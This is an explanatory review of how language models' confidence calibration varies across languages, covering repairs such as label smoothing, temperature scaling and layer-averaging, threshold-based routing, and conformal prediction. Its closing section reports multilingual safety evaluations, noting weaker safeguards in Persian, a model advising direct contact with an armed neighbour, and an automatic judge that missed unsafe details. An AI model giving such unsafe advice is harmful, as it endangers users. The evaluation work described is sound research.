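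*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models should be calibrated after training with cross-entropy, the standard loss that penalises a model for giving the correct next token a low probability, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, and calibration still got worse. Their result may be compatible with the prediction, which presumably holds for material like the training data, because exam questions in 42 languages are not much like the tuning examples.

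### Label smoothing

Ordinary training treats the correct token as 100% certain, so a model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in it. Label smoothing replaces that target with a softer one. With $K$ possible tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the loss for one prediction is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,\delta_k + \frac{\beta}{K}\right]\log P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$, and $\delta_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If there were only four tokens and $\beta$ were 0.1, the target would be 92.5% for the correct token and 2.5% for each of the others. A model that went above 92.5% would increase its loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) explains that this encourages a model to be less confident on all examples, which may be why it can work in Hebrew without any Hebrew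 training data.

In Gemma, smoothing almost eliminated the damage to calibration from tuning on OpenHermes. Average ECE on GlobalMMLU fell from 31.7% to 4.4%, and accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points. Smoothing helped much less with Alpaca, where ECE fell from 24.2% to 17.0%. It sometimes made calibration worse. When Mistral was tuned on Alpaca, its ECE in Amharic rose from 14.4% without smoothing to 20.4% at a smoothing rate of 0.1 and 32.1% at 0.2.

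A model that is close to guessing can also reach a low ECE easily. Huang and colleagues report how evenly each model spread its probability across the four options, measured as entropy, which would be 2 bits if every option always got 25%. In Hebrew, Gemma's entropy was 1.79 bits before tuning, 0.89 after tuning and 1.75 after tuning with smoothing. Smoothing therefore mostly restored the base model's more even probabilities, which suit an accuracy of 35%. The paper gives neither AUROC nor a Brier score, so it doesn't show whether the smoothed confidence helps distinguish Gemma's right Hebrew answers from its wrong ones.

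### One correction for all languages

Other repairs leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores $s_i$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If one option has a score of 2 and three others have 0, the first gets a probability of 71% at $T = 1$, 48% at $T = 2$ and 95% at $T = 0.5$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers in a labelled sample most probable.

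Isotonic regression uses a labelled sample to fit a curve from confidence to the share of correct answers, requiring only that the curve never falls. If answers given with 80% confidence are right half the time, the curve maps 80% to about 50%. It can correct overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another, which a single temperature often can't.

Zhou and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression to 15,000 MMMLU questions pooled across languages, then tested both methods on new questions. Aya's average ECE fell from 24.4% to 15.4% with temperature scaling and to 9.2% with isotonic regression. LLaMA3's average ECE rose from 22.4% to 23.4% with temperature scaling and fell only to 20.2% with isotonic regression.

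The difference makes sense given how the two models err. Aya is generally overconfident, so lowering its confidence in every language helps. LLaMA3's errors vary by language. In the earlier measurements, its mean confidence was 19 points below its accuracy in Japanese, 11 below in Korean and 9 below in Arabic, but within a point of it in Bengali and Swahili and 2 points above it in Yoruba. A temperature that corrected its confidence in Japanese would make it more overconfident in Yoruba.

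Fitting a temperature for each language avoids this conflict. Ahuja and colleagues tried it on XLM-R, the older model they had trained on English tasks. When the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, a temperature fitted to English reduced average ECE outside English from 13.3% to 6.7%, and temperatures fitted to each language reduced it to 5.4%. About 500 labelled examples per language were enough. Combining separate temperatures with label smoothing reduced average ECE to 4.1%, with no language above 4.6%. The test included Arabic and Urdu, so these methods worked in at least two right-to-left languages. On a second task, choosing the more plausible cause or effect, separate temperatures did no better than the English one, and label smoothing helped far more than either.

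### Confidence at earlier layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and its output probabilities normally come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, the method from the letter-counting studies, to test whether an earlier layer would give better-calibrated confidence.

Let $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$, $W$ the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token, and $L$ the last layer. The experiment had three steps:

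1. Record the answer $\hat{y}_L$ that the model gives at the last layer, and whether it is correct.
2. At every layer, compute $\mathbf{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell)$ and take the probability of that same answer, $\text{Conf}_\ell = [\mathbf{p}_\ell]_{\hat{y}_L}$.
3. Compute a separate ECE for each layer from these confidences.

Suppose the model answers B, with a probability of 30% at the last layer and 45% three layers earlier. The answer stays B whichever layer's probability is used as the confidence. Keeping the answer fixed also avoids a problem that *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found in a test on fake news, where the most probable token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter.

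In English, LLaMA3's ECE improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest before the last layer, at layer 24 of 32 or later, and then rose. Reading confidence at layer 29 instead of the last layer reduced ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but made it slightly worse in English. The other model families and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model showed the same pattern.

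Their explanation is that languages share representations in the later middle layers, and that English-centred training then fits the last layers to English output. Kyriakou and colleagues found some support for this by removing layers from their French confidence probe. Removing middle layers made the probe worse in other languages, while removing late layers sometimes improved it, probably because the late layers contain information specific to French. A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well, but its AUROC depended on much the same layers, so the signal seems to come mainly from the middle of the model.

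An earlier layer of LLaMA3 may also look better calibrated because it gives the option letters more probability. The multiple-choice results suggested that the model sometimes puts much of its probability on other tokens, which would explain the difference if it happens mainly in the last layers. Recomputing the confidence over the four letters alone would test this. The fake-news study made that comparison with two letters, and its main ECE results changed by at most about 5 points, but it didn't compare languages.

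Models normally rescale their activations just before the output layer. The fake-news study includes this step, but Zhou and colleagues' printed formula omits it. If their code also omitted it for the earlier layers, part of the difference between those layers and the last one would come from the scale of the activations.

### A different set of layers for each language

Zhou and colleagues turned the finding into a repair that they call LACE, for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. For each language $k$, it selects every layer that has a lower ECE than the last one on a labelled sample, and averages the probabilities from those layers:

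$$S_k = \{\ell : \text{ECE}_k(\ell) < \text{ECE}_k(L)\}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{p}}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\ell \in S_k}\mathbf{p}_\ell$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of layers selected for the language. A temperature or an isotonic curve fitted to the same language can then correct the result. The model needs no retraining and almost no extra computation, because it computes the activations anyway. These are the MMMLU results on new questions, averaged over languages, with ECE before the slash and AUROC after it, in percent:

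| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 8B | Aya 8B | LLaMA3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 / 64.1 | 24.4 / 68.3 | 23.5 / 65.2 |
| Last layer, isotonic | 20.2 / 63.5 | 9.2 / 68.1 | 19.0 / 65.1 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3 / 71.4 | 17.6 / 66.7 | 16.3 / 84.6 |
| LACE | 6.0 / 72.9 | 11.4 / 68.4 | 6.1 / 79.4 |
| LACE, isotonic | 3.1 / 69.1 | 3.5 / 67.1 | 2.8 / 78.8 |

The gains in AUROC are the most important result for LLaMA3. Changing only the general level of confidence can't improve AUROC, so the earlier layers must contain information about which answers are right that the last layer's probability lacks. For Aya, LACE corrects only the level of confidence and doesn't improve AUROC.

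The ECE figures are harder to interpret because of the earlier doubts about how the researchers weighted their bins, and because LACE uses ECE to choose its layers. The Brier score doesn't have these problems, and LACE has less of an advantage on it. For the smaller LLaMA3, averaging one set of good layers for all languages gave an ECE of 11.8% and a Brier score of 20.2%. LACE halved the ECE, but its Brier score was slightly worse, at 20.5%. With isotonic regression, the best single layer in the 70-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score (13.8%) than LACE (15.4%).

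The comparison also favours LACE because it uses a separate labelled sample from each language, while the corrections to the last layer had to fit all languages at once. Applying a separate isotonic curve to the last layer for each language might come close to LACE on ECE, but it couldn't reproduce the gain in AUROC.

LACE used about 1,000 labelled questions per language to choose layers. The layers chosen with 500 questions had an average overlap of 0.88 with the original choice, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap fell to 0.65 with 200 questions and 0.51 with 100. The smaller samples seem to be subsets of the larger one, which would raise the overlap, and the paper doesn't report how ECE changed with fewer questions. Labels from another task are only a partial substitute. When the researchers applied layers chosen on Belebele to MMMLU, LLaMA3's ECE fell from 22.2% to 15.6%.

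LACE helped less with written answers. On the MGSM arithmetic problems, it halved LLaMA3's average ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%, but on the MKQA factual questions it cut ECE only from 25.7% to 21.1%. In English, ECE rose by about three points on both tests. LACE should pick only layers that are better calibrated than the final one, so the rise suggests that the samples, drawn from 100 questions per language, were too small to choose layers reliably.

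### English-centred training as a cause

The layer experiment is the best evidence that English-centred training harms calibration in other languages, because English and the other languages behave differently inside the same model. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment doesn't vary the training. Aya's best-calibrated layers also come before the final one, even though Cohere built it to cover many languages, so a focus on English can't be the whole explanation.

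Huang and colleagues changed the training, but only by adding examples in high-resource languages. Calibration often worsened about as much in English as in Hebrew, so their results are stronger evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration than that the use of English examples does. A direct test would tune one copy of a base model on English examples and another on Hebrew translations of them, then compare the two models' calibration in both languages.

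Their base models provide some of the best evidence on the other possible causes. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 2.0% in English, 2.8% in Hebrew and 2.5% in Arabic. The tokenizer and the shortage of Hebrew text were already present, yet neither had produced a large gap in ECE. Both could still have reduced the model's accuracy in Hebrew, which was 21 points below its accuracy in English, and perhaps its AUROC, which the study doesn't report.

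The LLaMA3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested is Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. On a very similar Arabic test, it was underconfident, with an ECE of 33.1%, whereas Huang and colleagues' tuned models became overconfident. The two studies' models had different post-training, and their prompts and scoring also differed. Such details can change ECE substantially. Terranova and colleagues found that the average ECE of option probabilities was 11% with a plain prompt and 28% when the model also had to express its confidence in words. A high ECE in Arabic may therefore reflect how the model was tested more than the language itself.

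None of these experiments manipulates tokenization or reading direction, so they can't rule out an effect of either. Terranova and colleagues found that language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. None of their languages is written from right to left, so reading direction can't explain that association.

### Remedies for Hebrew and for letter tasks

Researchers have tried at least one remedy, label smoothing, in Hebrew. In Huang and colleagues' per-language results, it worked very well for Gemma tuned on OpenHermes but slightly increased ECE for Mistral tuned on the same data. Belebele includes Hebrew, but the LACE results on that benchmark are averages over many languages, so they don't show how well LACE works in Hebrew. All these results are for multiple-choice questions.

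No published study seems to have tried any of these remedies on letter tasks, in any language. A correction fitted to exam questions would probably transfer badly to them. On the letter tasks in *EXECUTE*, Llama 3.3 did far better in Amharic than in English or Arabic, the opposite of what one would expect on an exam. A temperature that lowered its confidence to match poor Amharic exam results could make it badly underconfident when spelling Amharic words.

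Earlier layers look more promising for reading confidence. Datta and colleagues found that the last layers of several models raised the probability of a wrong letter count above that of the right one, even in English, so reading confidence before those layers might give the wrong answers less weight. This would differ from the exam results, where the last layer was best for English.

Labelled data would be much easier to get for Hebrew letter tasks than for exam questions. A program can take a Hebrew word list and produce thousands of questions about letters and positions with exact answers, as long as it handles final letters and vowel marks consistently. Choosing layers or fitting a temperature for these tasks would therefore take little effort, though someone would still have to check that the correction held for new words and other kinds of letter questions.

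## Systems that act on a confidence score

Software can act on a model's confidence without anyone reading the answer. A program accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person or a stronger model. The share of questions whose answers it accepts is its coverage. If a developer sets the threshold using English data, miscalibration in another language can cause the program to accept too many wrong answers or reject right ones. Recent studies have measured both problems, though none includes tasks about letters or positions.

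### An English threshold in thirteen other languages

Decision models are language models that developers fine-tune to return a probability for each option of a fixed question, such as which department should handle a message. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models with 26 to 57 billion parameters, nearly all of the top entries on an English leaderboard for decision models. They compared English with 13 other languages on parallel items covering knowledge, reasoning, reading, intent and several other kinds of task. Arabic is the only right-to-left language among them.

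For each model, they chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. Here are six of them, averaged over the 25 models. The first two columns of figures give the change from English in percentage points, and the last gives the percentage of accepted answers that were right:

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accepted answers right |
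|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8 |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | 93.4 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |

In Arabic, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by only 1.8, so overconfidence grew by 2.3 points, and it grew in all 25 models. Although that increase looks small, the developer got an error rate of 7.6% instead of the intended 5%. In Tamil the error rate doubled. Even in Malay, where confidence fell almost as much as accuracy, the threshold let through more errors than in English. Mean confidence covers every answer, while the error rate at a threshold depends only on the most confident ones, so one can change without the other.

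Arabic falls between Chinese and Hindi in this table, so there is no sign that reading direction has an effect of its own. Overconfidence grew more in Arabic than in Russian, which tokenizers split about as heavily, but the 95% intervals overlap (1.5 to 3.2 points for Arabic and 0.6 to 2.1 for Russian). The true losses may be somewhat larger in all these languages, because a language model translated about a fifth of the items and its translations were easier for the models than human ones.

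### How much depends on the base model

Developers build decision models by fine-tuning a general-purpose base model, here mostly Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Du and colleagues found that language explains 60% of the variation in accuracy loss across all 325 pairs of model and language, and the base model explains 34%. Nearly all of the base model's share comes from its interaction with language, so a base model can be weak in one language and ordinary in the rest.

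The effect of the base model is clearest in Tamil, where all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In Arabic, the average loss for each base model was between 3.8 and 4.7 points, so choosing a different base would have made little difference.

Language explains 42% of the variation in how much overconfidence grows, the base model explains 20%, and differences between models on the same base explain 22%. A developer's fine-tuning therefore has more influence on how well confidence follows accuracy than on how much accuracy falls. The top model on the English leaderboard, karpo-decision-31B, had the largest growth in overconfidence in Arabic of all 25 models, at 3.6 points. Jeffan-31B-1710 has the same base and ranks 17th, but its overconfidence grew by only 1.2 points.

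The tokenizer alone probably didn't cause most of Qwen3.5's loss in Tamil. The base model lost 16.3 points without fine-tuning, but the two published decision models built on it lost only 4.6 on average, and fine-tuning doesn't normally change a model's tokenizer. This evidence is rough, because the untuned and published models ran with different software and prompts, and Du and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5 themselves, using 288,000 training items, the loss fell to 9.6 points at best.

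### Why a new threshold costs coverage

The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each language. In Arabic, using 200 labelled items to set the threshold brought the accuracy of accepted answers to 94.6%, close to the target. With only 50 items, accuracy was 93.6%.

A stricter confidence threshold rejects right answers along with wrong ones. To reach 95% accuracy, a program could accept 84.8% of the models' answers in English, 79.2% in Malay, 72.2% in Arabic and 60.0% in Tamil. Out of every 100 questions, it would deliver about 81 right answers in English and 69 in Arabic.

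Coverage falls both because there are more wrong answers to exclude and because confidence separates them less well from the right ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell from 88.2% in English to 86.8% in Arabic, and from 89.5% to 85.3% in Tamil. Chinese shows how much weaker separation can matter. Accuracy fell only half as much in Chinese as in Arabic, but AUROC fell more, from 87.8% to 85.1%, and coverage was practically the same as in Arabic, at 72.0%.

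Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because it hardly changes the ranking of answers. It did improve calibration with 500 labelled items per language, lowering average ECE outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but 50 items brought no improvement. A temperature fitted to English data overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points. For the two Qwen3.5 models, scaling raised ECE from 4.8% to 8.9% even with 500 items.

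Before correction, English had a higher ECE (5.2%) than the other languages. ECE pools all the items in a language, including rejected answers, and counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A developer who checked only ECE would have had no reason to expect more errors above the threshold outside English.

The loss of coverage can be far more severe when a model is weak in a language. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in 16 African languages, including Amharic. He asked what share of the questions a model could answer, most confident first, while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. If $r(\kappa)$ is the error rate when the model answers only the most confident share $\kappa$ of the questions, the measure is

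$$\max\{\kappa : r(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

where $r_{\text{English}}$ is its error rate when it answers every English question. The average was 7.6%. Recalibration that preserves the order of the answers can't raise this figure, since the most confident 7.6% are the same answers before and after.

AUROC for these questions was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match the lower accuracy in the African languages, the difference nearly disappeared, because confidence also predicted correctness poorly on those questions. When he instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the difference remained. But the models still answered the African versions less accurately, so the result doesn't show whether their confidence was less reliable or the questions were harder for them.

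### Right answers sent to a person

The best evidence on Hebrew comes from commercial systems. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 short requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, to decision services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The service had to pick what the user wanted from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The researchers counted a request as handled automatically if the chosen option had a probability of at least 90%. In each cell, accuracy comes before the slash and coverage after it, in percent:

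| Language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78 / 59 | 88 / 75 | 88 / 78 |
| Russian | 76 / 56 | 86 / 72 | 85 / 75 |
| Hebrew | 76 / 51 | 83 / 68 | 85 / 71 |
| Persian | 75 / 47 | 84 / 71 | 84 / 70 |
| Urdu | 76 / 45 | 82 / 64 | 81 / 66 |
| Arabic | 71 / 43 | 77 / 60 | 79 / 64 |
| Amharic | 70 / 43 | 74 / 52 | 74 / 50 |
| Javanese | 64 / 27 | 70 / 47 | 73 / 55 |

English had the highest coverage in all three services. Accepted answers were rarely wrong in any language, with an error rate of 8.2% at most, so the main cost was right answers that the program passed to a person. The share of all requests with this outcome is

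$$\text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{error rate of accepted answers})$$

For OpenAI's service in English, where 5.1% of accepted answers were wrong, this share is 78% − 59% × 0.949, or 22%. The service's error rate for accepted answers was between zero and about 8% in every language, so the share is between 25% and 29% in Hebrew and between 28% and 32% in Arabic.

To remove the effect of accuracy, Yao and colleagues also looked only at requests that a service got right in both English and the other language. The share of these requests that the program handled was 5 to 10 points lower in Hebrew than in English, 10 to 16 points lower in Arabic, and 17 to 23 points lower in Amharic, depending on the service. In Russian, it was about 2 points lower for all three services. This fits an effect of writing direction, but the gap for Persian was also only 2 points with Microsoft's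 service, and all three services had their lowest coverage in a left-to-right language (Javanese for OpenAI, Tamil for Microsoft and Welsh for Perplexity).

ECE did not reveal the problem here either. For OpenAI's service, ECE was within 1.8 points of the English value in all 50 other languages, while coverage was as much as 32 points lower. A service can be well calibrated in two languages and still give lower confidence scores in one of them. Setting a separate threshold for each language, at an error rate of 5%, still left coverage in English 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages.

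Translating each request into English before sending it helped much more. On requests answered correctly in both versions, the average difference at the 90% threshold fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With separate thresholds at the 5% error rate, English still led by 7 to 14 points. These requests were originally written in English, which might make them unusually easy to translate back, but the improvement was about as large for the translations that least resembled the original.

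### Sending hard questions to a larger model

To save money, some systems give every question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is low. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Of these, only Urdu is written right to left. They paired a small and a larger model from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), all with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in reading comprehension, topic classification and academic knowledge. Their confidence score was the difference in probability between a model's two most probable options.

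In one version, the researchers ranked the questions in all four languages together and sent the least confident half to the larger model. In another, they sent the least confident half of each language. These are the averages over the three tests and three families, in percent:

| Language | Sent on, joint ranking | Accuracy, joint ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
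| Hindi | 50.9 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Bangla | 53.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Urdu | 52.1 | 47.9 | 47.6 |

Ranking the languages together gave English speakers slightly worse answers than equal shares for each language would have, and gave everyone else slightly better ones. Low confidence outside English helps the user here, because it leads to a stronger model instead of a queue for human review. English accuracy was still 13 points higher than Urdu accuracy. The pattern varied between models and tests, and Bangla had the smallest share sent to the stronger model in three of the nine combinations.

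On reading comprehension, the small Qwen3 model sent 28% of the English questions and 58% of the Urdu ones to the larger model. This gap is partly appropriate, because the small model got 72% of the English questions right and only 41% of the Urdu ones. But its confidence was also a worse guide to which Urdu errors the larger model could correct, with an AUROC of 64% compared with 79% in English. On the knowledge test, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying such errors in any language, and choosing questions at random worked about as well.

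A question passed to the larger model has to go through both models, so speakers of languages in which confidence is low wait longer more often. When the system passed on a quarter of the questions, it took 28% to 58% less time than using the larger model for all of them. When the Llama pair passed on half, it saved less than 1% of the time and used slightly more energy than the larger model alone.

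Part of the reason is that low-confidence questions tended to be longer. For the Llama pair, sending on a quarter of the questions took 179.5 seconds with the joint ranking and 169.1 with equal shares from each language, which was about the same as random selection. So almost all the extra time for that pair came from the mix of languages sent on, probably because the system chose more questions in languages whose text takes more tokens. The mix of languages accounted for about a third of the extra time for Qwen3 and almost none for Gemma 3.

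### Medical questions in Arabic and English

Mariya measured what happens when a system answers medical exam questions by confidence. She tested Qwen2.5 7B and Jais, an Arabic-centred model of the same size, on 4,927 Arabic and 2,816 English questions. The results, in percent, with ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before / after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
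| Qwen2.5, English | 56.1 | 38.6 / 6.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43.0 | 48.6 / 3.5 | 64.6 |
| Jais, English | 36.9 | 24.2 / 4.2 | 60.0 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8 | 30.9 / 4.2 | 57.9 |

Both models were more overconfident on the Arabic questions, but the two sets come from different exams and differ in subjects, level and number of options, so Mariya draws no conclusion about language. That caution seems right, since a Qwen2.5 model had a slightly lower ECE in Arabic than in English on the parallel questions that Zhou and colleagues used.

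Before correction, Qwen2.5 was more than 99% confident on over half of the Arabic questions, and 52% of those answers were right. A threshold of 99% would have accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the ECE, depending on the model and test, but it didn't make the confidence much more useful. If Qwen2.5 answered only the fifth of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate would be 10% in English and 35% in Arabic. For Jais in Arabic, scaling moved 98% of the answers into two narrow confidence ranges near 30%, which is about the same as its accuracy, so the ECE was low but the confidence gave almost no basis for deciding which answers to accept.

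### Returning several answers instead of one

A system can also return a set of options that probably includes the right one. Conformal prediction chooses the size of these sets so that, for example, 90% of them contain the right answer. The developer takes $m$ questions with known answers and records $1 - p$ for each, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cutoff $q$ is the value in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when these numbers run from smallest to largest. For a new question, the set contains every option $k$ with

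$$1 - p_k \le q$$

With 999 questions and an error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 900th number. If $q$ is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 15%.

This works even if the model is badly calibrated, provided that new questions are like the ones used to set the cutoff, but poor confidence scores make the sets larger. In Mariya's tests, the sets came within a percentage point of the 90% target for both models in both languages. With scaled probabilities, Qwen2.5's sets contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. For Jais, the figures were 86% and 89%. Two thirds of Jais's Arabic sets contained every option, so they didn't help the user narrow down the answer.

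The guarantee also applies to all questions together, not to each kind separately. Only 5% of Qwen2.5's Arabic sets had a single option, and that option was right 78% of the time. A program that acted whenever a set had a single option would be wrong on 22% of those questions, more than twice the 10% target.

A cutoff set on English questions is not guaranteed to work for Arabic ones. When Yao and colleagues used a separate cutoff for each language on OpenAI's service, the sets of answer options met the 90% target for including the correct answer, on average, in every language. A program can act on a set with a single option, but English's lead over the worst language in the share of these sets grew from 30 percentage points with a shared cutoff to 51 with separate ones, partly because the service rounds its probabilities.

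### Which letters count as an answer

All of these methods depend on reading the right probabilities, and in Arabic they can miss the probability a model assigns to Arabic option letters. Mariya labelled the options with Latin letters and gave the instruction in English, but Jais often answered with the Arabic counterpart, such as jeem for C. On the Arabic questions, the Latin letters had only 48% of the model's next-token probability. Adding the probability of each Arabic letter to that of its Latin counterpart raised this to 93%, but made no difference on the English questions.

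The choice changed Jais's predicted option for 1,746 of the 4,927 Arabic questions, or 35%, but the overall scores were similar. Accuracy was 29.7% with Latin letters alone and 30.8% with both, ECE was 31.0% and 30.9%, and AUROC differed by about one point. Gains and losses in accuracy mostly cancelled out, since Jais was right only under the first method on 385 questions and only under the second on 439. On the other 922, it went from one wrong option to another.

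However, the model's preference for C, mentioned earlier, roughly doubled when the scoring included the Arabic letters, though C was correct only 24% of the time. Jais also chose C for 49% of the English questions, where the Arabic letters played no part, so the scoring doesn't fully explain this preference. A developer who looked only at accuracy and calibration would have missed the choice of letters, but would have caught it by checking how much probability falls on the expected letters.

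## Whether safety and honesty evaluations would notice

An evaluation can reveal poor calibration in Hebrew only if it asks questions in Hebrew, records the model's confidence in its answers and reports Hebrew results separately. The honesty and safety tests in two system cards published in 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, don't do all three for any right-to-left language, and neither does a joint test by government safety institutes. These tests therefore can't show whether the models are well or poorly calibrated in those languages.

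### Languages and measures

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model before release. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its original tests of factual honesty were all in English, and that it added ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in twelve languages, to broaden them. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, doesn't include ECLeKTic in its honesty section. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the joint test, in which institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union examined two open models.

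The table compares these tests with the study of decision models by Du and colleagues from the previous section.

| Test | Languages | Right-to-left languages | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, obscure facts | English | none | right, wrong or uncertain |
| Mythos Preview, ECLeKTic | 12 | Hebrew | right, wrong or uncertain |
| Mythos 5.1, obscure facts | not stated | not stated | right, wrong or abstained |
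| Mythos 5.1, honesty under pressure | not stated | not stated | whether the model contradicts its own stated belief |
| Fable 5.1, harmful and harmless requests | 7 | Arabic | whether the model helps or refuses |
| Fable 5.1, exam questions (GlobalMMLU) | 42 | Hebrew, Arabic and others | accuracy |
| Joint test, safeguards | 10 | Persian | whether the response is acceptable, and whether it is a refusal |
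| Decision models | 14 | Arabic | accuracy and confidence |

Only the last test records a confidence score. The obscure facts for Mythos 5.1 come from one of the datasets in the first row, so they were probably in English too. Other developers may cover more languages or measure confidence directly.

ECLeKTic could show whether a model is worse at recognising its limits in Hebrew than in English, because it contains the same questions in both languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of the dataset's twelve languages when Google built it. Anthropic summarises the results as a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't change the score.

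The net score rewards a model for abstaining when it is probably wrong, but it is a coarse measure of calibration. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it changes the score by an average of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so the model gains by answering when $p$ is above 50% and by abstaining when it is below. Beyond that point, its exact confidence makes no difference. A model that is 99% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time gets the same score as one that is 60% confident in them.

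The net score also rises with knowledge. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 75 right, while another answers only 50, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. Both have a net score of 50, although the first gave no sign of which answers were wrong and the second abstained on every question it couldn't answer. Anthropic takes Mythos Preview's high net scores on obscure facts as a sign of better calibration than in earlier models, but greater knowledge could also have raised the scores. In the September tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, yet the two models' net scores were within the margin of error. A lower net score in Hebrew could likewise reflect less knowledge, worse calibration, or both.

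Averages over many languages can also hide a problem in one of them. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across seven languages, with a margin of error of 0.73 points. If each language had the same number of requests, a rate five points lower in Arabic alone would reduce the combined figure by only 0.7 points. Averaging can hide even more on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages. Mean accuracy there was 94.0% for Fable 5.1 and 93.6% for the older Fable 5. Nothing suggests that accuracy in Hebrew fell between the two models, but it could have fallen by almost 17 points without lowering the average if the other languages had improved by 0.8 points each.

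### Persian in the joint test

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced a joint test to find out whether results change with the language of the evaluation. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Persian (Farsi) was the only one written from right to left.

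Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. On average across the languages, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise when it warns that safety training can degrade outside English. The results support that warning but show only a modest loss.

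The Persian part used 248 prompts and produced 496 responses from the two models. In 21 cases the Persian response was unacceptable and the English one acceptable, and in six both were unacceptable. Vij and colleagues don't count the cases where only the English response was unacceptable, so the net difference between the languages was at most 21 in 496, or about four percentage points. But the Persian prompts covered only private and sensitive information, intellectual property and non-violent crime. They didn't include attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, the category with the weakest safeguards overall.

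Most of the 21 responses were generally safe but contained an unsafe detail. When asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised the user writing in English to avoid contact and report the activity, but told the user writing in Persian to talk to the neighbour directly. The language model used as an automatic judge overlooked such details and marked the responses acceptable. An evaluation that included Persian but relied on this judge would therefore have missed most of the difference.

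The judge made other mistakes that depended on language. Persian refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a flat refusal would be impolite, but the judge recognised a response as a refusal only if the refusal came first. It also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Persian one whose hero had an Afghan name. Overall, it disagreed with the human reviewer on 8.9% of the Persian responses and 18.9% of the Japanese ones, so right-to-left writing doesn't seem to be the judge's main difficulty.

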